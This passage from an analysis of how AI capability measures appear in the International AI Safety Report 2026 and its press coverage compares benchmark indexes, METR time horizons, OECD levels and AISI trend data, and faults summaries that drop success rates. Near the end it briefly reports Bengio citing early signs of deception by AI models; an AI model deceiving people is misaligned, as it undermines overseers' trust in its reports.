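For GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, the formula gives a time horizon of about three hours, compared with METR's original estimate of two hours and 17 minutes. Small differences in ability produce large differences in time. If ability rises by 0.55 units a year, the formula implies that the horizon doubles about every four months, although the paper's main text gives five months. Extending the trend to October 2028 gave a horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Ho and colleagues call this forecast naive. The range is wide, which is a good reason to include it whenever the forecast is shown to ministers.

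### Does the choice of tests decide the result?

An index reflects the benchmarks that go into it. If most of them test mathematics and programming, the score of a model that improves mainly in those fields will rise quickly. Anthropic uses an adapted version of Epoch AI's code with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, even though the method is the same.

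When Epoch AI launched its combined index, it said it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks. Users could then see how much a trend depends on which benchmarks are included. But advocates might choose the benchmarks that support their case, so a government publication would have to fix its list in advance.

The scores also come from different testers. Epoch AI ran some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions, but took other results from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models. AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% over the best model with a basic scaffold. Combining many tests reduces errors that raise some scores and lower others, but it does not remove errors that favour newer models on most tests, such as those caused by contamination or by allowing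 more test-time compute over time.

Using the index would also make the International AI Safety Report even more dependent on Epoch AI, which already supplies most of the report's recent scores. Google DeepMind funded the research behind the index, which ranks Google's models, and employs two of the paper's five authors. Epoch AI describes the index as its own independent product, and outsiders can check the calculation because the paper's code is public. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Epoch AI's summary of the paper, calls the work "just an early attempt" and lists comparable test conditions among the things that still need work.

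### Does one number hide uneven abilities?

The 2026 Report objects to a single metric because the same system can perform very differently on different tasks. For example, it can answer graduate-level science questions and fail to count the objects in a picture. If every model does badly at counting, the formula gives the counting test a high difficulty, and the models can still share one scale. But a reader who sees only the models' scores on that scale will not know that they are bad at counting.

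The formula predicts scores less accurately when models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, and chose it for simplicity. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Two models with the same index could therefore suit different jobs. But models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and the predictions were fairly accurate overall, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40.

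Adding people to the scale causes a more serious problem. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans and hard for AI, so no single order of difficulty fits both. It gives each test-taker four ability scores instead of one. Four scores show more of the unevenness in abilities, but they are harder to explain, and deciding what each one represents again requires the missing taxonomy of capabilities.

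In a publication about risk, the strongest argument against using an index alone is that it hides which abilities have improved. A five-point rise could come from better mathematics or better biology, and a health ministry would need to know which. This is a weak argument against showing an index beside the separate scores, because readers could then see both the overall pace of progress and the source of the gains.

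### The UN panel charted both

Five months after the 2026 Report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) included both individual benchmarks and a combined index. Its first chart has separate lines for Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, and a later one shows the Epoch Capabilities Index next to METR's time horizons. Bengio co-chairs the panel, so he evidently doesn't object in principle to publishing an index.

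The index in that chart rose by 8.1 points per year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points per year afterwards. The time horizon doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and has doubled every 4.6 months since. The index did not include METR's tasks when Epoch AI launched it. If that is still true, the speed-up appears in two largely separate sets of tests, which is better evidence than either set alone. The two measures place the speed-up six months apart and differ on its size. The pace of progress almost doubled on the index but increased by a little under 50% on the time horizon.

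Some of the faster rise could come from the choice of benchmarks. Reasoning systems, which arrived in late 2024, improved most in mathematics and programming, so an index with many tests in those fields would rise faster than one with few. Ho and colleagues had also described the long trend as roughly straight. The bend is therefore a newer interpretation of this kind of data, and it depends on where the analyst allows the line to change direction.

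The caption states that the index combines roughly 40 benchmarks, but doesn't cover what a point means or which two models fix the scale. It does describe a time horizon in terms of how long a human expert would need for a task. The panel's executive summary mentions the growth in task length but not the index, perhaps because a score in points would have needed too much explanation.

The panel's separate scores have such problems too. It shows the best FrontierMath score rising from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The 19% is hard to reconcile with the roughly 10% that Epoch AI first measured for o3 a few months later. The panel may use results on the corrected problems, but the caption does not specify the version.

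### The OECD's described levels

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates AI on nine human abilities rather than in abstract points (*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*, 2025). Three concern the physical world: seeing, handling objects and the intelligence a robot needs. The other six are using language, dealing with people, solving problems, being creative, learning and remembering, and thinking critically, including about one's own thinking.

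The OECD describes five levels of each ability in words. Level 1 covers things AI mastered long ago, and at level 5 AI can do everything people can do with that ability. The indicators took five years to develop. Thirty-two experts wrote the chapters of the technical report behind them, and another 25 reviewed it.

The OECD argues that benchmark results alone are unclear to people outside the field, and that even researchers don't know how they relate to real work. Its levels are easier to read than percentages or index points. They also set a stricter standard of reliability. The OECD says a system must "consistently and reliably" show most aspects of the ability that a level describes to reach that level. A model that solves 60% of a hard benchmark gets credit for it on Epoch AI's index, but might not qualify for the matching OECD level.

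Five broad levels show the pace of change poorly, because a system can improve a great deal without reaching the next one. Many of the higher levels also lack adequate benchmarks, so experts have to rely on their own judgement. The first ratings described the state of AI in November 2024, before OpenAI announced o3, and were a year old by the 2026 Report's cut-off. The ratings also cover every type of AI, including specialised robots, whereas the International AI Safety Report is about general-purpose systems.

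Bengio and colleagues knew the indicators well. They cite them in the 2026 Report and developed its four scenarios for 2030 with the OECD. They give no reason for not charting the ratings, but the ratings' age and wider scope are plausible ones.

The OECD has itself since produced a combined number, the "total gap index", which compares what AI can do with what each occupation requires, according to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*. Office and administrative jobs have the smallest gap. The OECD stresses that the index measures exposure to AI and does not predict job losses. An index like this is easier to interpret than a general one because it compares AI with the requirements of a specific job.

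### What "most experts agree" AI can do

The 2026 Report's own summary of capabilities is Table 1.4, which lists five things that "most experts agree" general-purpose AI can do and five that it cannot. Most of the entries fall into natural pairs:

| Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|
| Hold a fluent conversation in many languages | Perform as well in languages with much less digital presence than English |
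| Write and debug code for narrow, well-defined tasks | Carry out projects lasting several days independently |
| Solve exam-style mathematics and science problems at graduate level | Solve problems that need new insight or complex chains of reasoning |
| Create highly realistic images and short videos | Do useful physical work with robots, such as housework |
| Help with research, for example by reviewing literature and analysing data | Write text without false statements with very high reliability |

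The table shows unevenness better than any of the charts. It includes languages and physical work, which the score charts leave out, and readers can understand it without knowing about benchmarks. An official deciding whether to use AI in a public service would probably find the entry on false statements more useful than a GPQA Diamond score.

Nobody can check the consensus in Table 1.4, because the table cites no survey and doesn't define "most" or specify how often a system must succeed to count as able to do something. The OECD at least publishes a rule for reaching each level. A list of yes-or-no statements also can't show that a system is getting close to gaining an ability.

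Such a list can go out of date without visible sign. The entry on problems that need new insight looked reasonable in early 2026, but by spring the best model was solving 88% of FrontierMath, where a typical problem takes a specialist several hours. A chart of scores would at least have shown them rising towards that level.

### Why AISI keeps its measures separate

AISI, which helps run the International AI Safety Report's secretariat, does not use an overall index in its own trends report. The trends report shows the best results so far for cyber security, autonomy, and chemistry and biology side by side, each in a unit that suits the field. AISI's tests focus on abilities that matter for national security and public safety.

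For cyber security, the unit is the professional experience a task requires. Models completed apprentice-level tasks, which require less than a year, about half the time in 2025, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete a task normally requiring more than ten years of experience. For laboratory work, AISI scores written instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means at least one essential part is missing and the procedure would fail. Models first produced workable instructions in late 2024.

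These units have thresholds that matter in practice, and an average across fields would hide them. Even within biology, progress is uneven. AISI found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but struggled to put them together in the right order. A single biology score could rise because retrieval improved, even if models still struggled to order the sequences.

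AISI also had less need for an index because it aimed to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers. It runs most of the tests itself, so it can give every model the same tasks and doesn't have to connect results from different sources. The International AI Safety Report runs no tests of its own, and the models it charts have often been tested on different benchmarks, which is the problem Epoch AI designed its index to solve.

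## Which numbers reach the summaries that policymakers read?

The 2026 Report has 220 pages and 1,451 references, according to the think-tank briefing *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026). Readers with less time can turn to the one-page list of key developments, the three-page executive summary or the press release, none of which includes any of the scores in the main chart. Most of the results they do include concern the Mathematical Olympiad, expert-level science and the length of software tasks.

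The First Key Update also had shorter versions: a page of highlights, a press release (PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025), and the Transformer article by Bengio and the two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl.

| Text | Mathematical Olympiad | Benchmark scores | Task length | Main caveat about capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Key Update, highlights | Gold-medal level | Over 60% on SWE-bench Verified | None | Low success rates on more realistic workplace tasks |
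| First Key Update, press release | None | Over 60%, then over 70%, on an unnamed benchmark | None | None beside the scores |
| First Key Update, Transformer article | None | About 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath; 85% on GPQA Diamond | Over two hours, "with 50% reliability" | Success below 40% on realistic workplace benchmarks |
| 2026 Report, key developments | Gold-medal performance | None | About half an hour, "reliably" | Failures at some seemingly simple tasks |
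| 2026 Report, executive summary | None | None for general capabilities | None | Test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk |
| 2026 Report, press release | Gold-medal performance | None, but a claim to have passed PhD-level experts | "Multiple hours" | Failures at some seemingly simple tasks |

The executive summary has the fewest numbers and the most detailed caveats. Its only test percentage is from a security competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Bengio and colleagues also list specific weaknesses there, such as counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in long jobs. An official who reads only this summary is unlikely to overrate a benchmark score but has no figure for how fast AI is improving.

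The summaries leave out most of the context for the Olympiad result. The key developments and the press release attribute it to "leading AI systems", which a reader could easily take to mean the products then on sale. Both omit the structured test setting, the systems' specialisation in mathematics and that OpenAI had not released its model.

### How reliable is "reliably"?

In the report's key developments, Bengio and colleagues write that AI agents "can now reliably complete some tasks" that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The half hour matches the time horizon at 80% success, which is the task length at which agents fail about one time in five.

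Elsewhere, the International AI Safety Report cautions that even 80% reliability is probably too low for much unsupervised work, and it describes reliability as a bottleneck for agents.

The growth from 10 minutes to 30 is meaningful only at a fixed success rate, which the sentence leaves out. The claim about "some" half-hour tasks is plausible by itself, because an agent that succeeds at a task once usually succeeds again, so the best agents probably complete many half-hour tasks almost every time. But OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, had a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, so it could almost certainly complete some half-hour tasks consistently too, and the comparison with the previous year makes no sense.

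The sentence could have included the success rate without being any longer: "AI agents now complete about 80% of software tasks that take a programmer half an hour; a year ago, they managed this only for tasks of under 10 minutes." In the summary of its trends report, AISI gives both the task length and the success rate, reporting more than 40% success on hour-long software tasks. The First Key Update had also given both, in the key information box at the start of its capability chapter, which mentions a 50% success rate on some coding tasks of over two hours.

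The equivalent box in section 1.3 of the 2026 Report omits the 80% rate from its projection of days-long tasks by 2030. The rate appears only later, in the main text and the chart's caption.

### Half an hour or multiple hours?

Bengio's office issued the press release the day the 2026 Report came out. The version AAP carried states that in 2025 leading systems "became able to autonomously complete some software engineering tasks" that would take a programmer "multiple hours". The list of key developments instead gives "about half an hour".

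Both statements probably come from the same measurements. The best systems had a 50% time horizon of just over two hours, which would explain the press release's figure, and an 80% time horizon of about half an hour. Because neither text gives the success rate, a reader of both cannot tell why one figure is at least four times the other. The press release also adds the word "autonomously" to a result that seems to rest on a 50% success rate.

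Two days later, Bengio's office reissued the press release with a new link and a quotation from Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology. The capability claims in the updated version from AAP are unchanged.

### Did AI exceed PhD-level experts?

The press release's claim that leading systems "exceeded PhD-level expert performance on science benchmarks" has better support. The chapter's main evidence is GPQA Diamond, on which the best models of 2025 beat even the highest published expert score. The plural "benchmarks" is also fair, since the 2026 Report includes another result, highlighted by Fattahi, in which OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

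The chapter limits the claim more carefully than the press release does. Bengio and colleagues write that AI has passed graduate-level performance on "some scientific benchmarks", and they name GPQA Diamond. The press release omits both "some" and the benchmark's name. The chapter also lists science problems that need new insight among the things AI cannot do, while the press release mentions only that systems still fail at some seemingly simple tasks.

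The claim's strength also varies within the 2026 Report. The Report says in its introduction that AI answers PhD-level science questions "as well as subject-matter experts", and at the start of Chapter 1 that AI matches or exceeds experts on standardised tests. The press release uses the strongest version.

### The numbers of October 2025

The highlights of the First Key Update report that the best models complete over 60% of SWE-bench Verified, and add the useful warning that success rates on more realistic workplace tasks remain low. They leave out the evidence of contamination, which appears beside the chart. They also describe the tasks as "real-world software engineering tasks", whereas the chapter specifies that the problems are small to medium-sized.

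The press release carried by PR Newswire repeats the 60% but omits the warning and the benchmark's name, so readers cannot easily look up what the tasks involve or what is wrong with them. It also changes the early 2024 score slightly, from "almost 0%" in the chapter to zero.

A remark in brackets adds, without naming who measured it, that performance had risen to over 70% since the writers finalised the text. If a developer produced the new figure instead of Epoch AI, some of the apparent jump from 60% to 70% may reflect the change of tester.

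The article in Transformer gives the fullest account of the three. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report a starting point for every score: about 5% on Humanity's Last Exam and 10% on FrontierMath at the beginning of 2025, and 75% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. They report that task length grew from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, and they include the success rate for tasks of that length. They also warn that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that do not carry over well to real applications.

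The article and the highlights came out on the same day but have no benchmark score in common. The article's FrontierMath figures also conflict with the Chair's note of January 2025. The note charted o3's reported score of about 25% from December 2024, while the article gives the best score as 10% at the beginning of 2025 and 25% in October. The 10% is probably the better starting point because it is close to what Epoch AI measured when it tested released models itself, but the article does not explain the difference.

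### What nine other texts repeated

A small sample of coverage shows which claims travelled further. It consists of nine English-language texts about the 2026 Report, and it is not a random selection. Five come from news sites:

- The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), which also ran as the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*
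- heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), translated from German
- BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*
- Briefly's *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems*
- Vietnam Investment Review's *International report maps AI safety landscape*

Two of the four summaries come from law blogs. Inside Privacy (2026) is written by lawyers at Covington, and *AI Safety* (2026) is a post on a smaller blog. The other two are Fattahi's briefing and *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

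| Source | Capability claims repeated | Success rate or test conditions beside them |
|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Olympiad gold; task length doubling every seven months, to several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030 | None |
| Fattahi | Olympiad gold; better than PhD-level experts; tasks of multiple hours | None |
| Vietnam Investment Review | The same three, in the press release's words | None |
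| *AI Safety* | Olympiad gold; tasks of about half an hour, "reliably" | None |
| Briefly | Olympiad gold; tasks of about 30 minutes | "Structured testing conditions" for the Olympiad; no success rate |
| BetaKit | Law and medical licensing exams; PhD-level science questions | None |
| Inside Privacy | Graduate-level mathematics and science problems | None |
| heise online | Progress in mathematics, programming, science and autonomous operation | No figures |
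| Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Capabilities "have continued to improve" | No figures |

Five of the nine summaries repeat a task length, but none of the five gives the success rate that goes with it. As a result, The Guardian and Fattahi contradict each other. The Guardian reports that AI could complete software tasks lasting several hours by 2027 if the trend continues, while Fattahi writes that AI can already complete tasks of multiple hours. Both follow their sources closely, but The Guardian used a projection at an 80% success rate and Fattahi used the press release.

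Small qualifications also disappeared. The press release refers to "some software engineering tasks", but Fattahi drops the "some". The briefing also suggests that even highly skilled occupations may face disruption, because AI matches or exceeds PhD-level experts on specific tasks. That may be right, but a multiple-choice test such as GPQA Diamond is weak evidence for it.

Fattahi does keep the success rate for a different result, AISI's finding on apprentice-level cyber security tasks. That rate is the finding itself, so a writer can hardly report the result without it. This is only one example, but it suggests that more readers would have seen the 80% if it had been in the key developments.

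Summaries include the Report's general limitations much more often than its success rates. The Irish Examiner includes the chapter's statement that "reliable automation of long or complex tasks remains infeasible". BetaKit and heise online mention that AI systems have trouble counting objects, and Inside Privacy notes that agents cannot yet do the long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully. These limitations all appear in plain words in the 2026 Report, and a journalist can repeat them without explaining how a benchmark works.

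### Influence on policy, and the writers' reasons

There is no direct evidence that any of these numbers changed a government's decision. Governments cite few of them in public statements. Vaishnaw and Britain's Kanishka Narayan, the ministers quoted in the updated press release from AAP, mention no capability figures, and the Australian web page contains none. Officials may still have seen the figures in private briefings or in the full text.

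The writers do not appear to have explained publicly why they chose "reliably", or why the press release and the key developments use different task lengths. They come closest in the Transformer article, where Bengio, Clare and Prunkl introduce their scores as striking results from areas where answers are easy to verify. Speaking to Transformer for the launch of the 2026 Report (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026), Bengio emphasised concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year", such as early signs of deception by AI models. Published criticism of the wording is hard to find. METR's critics have concentrated on how it measures time horizons, not on how the summaries describe them.
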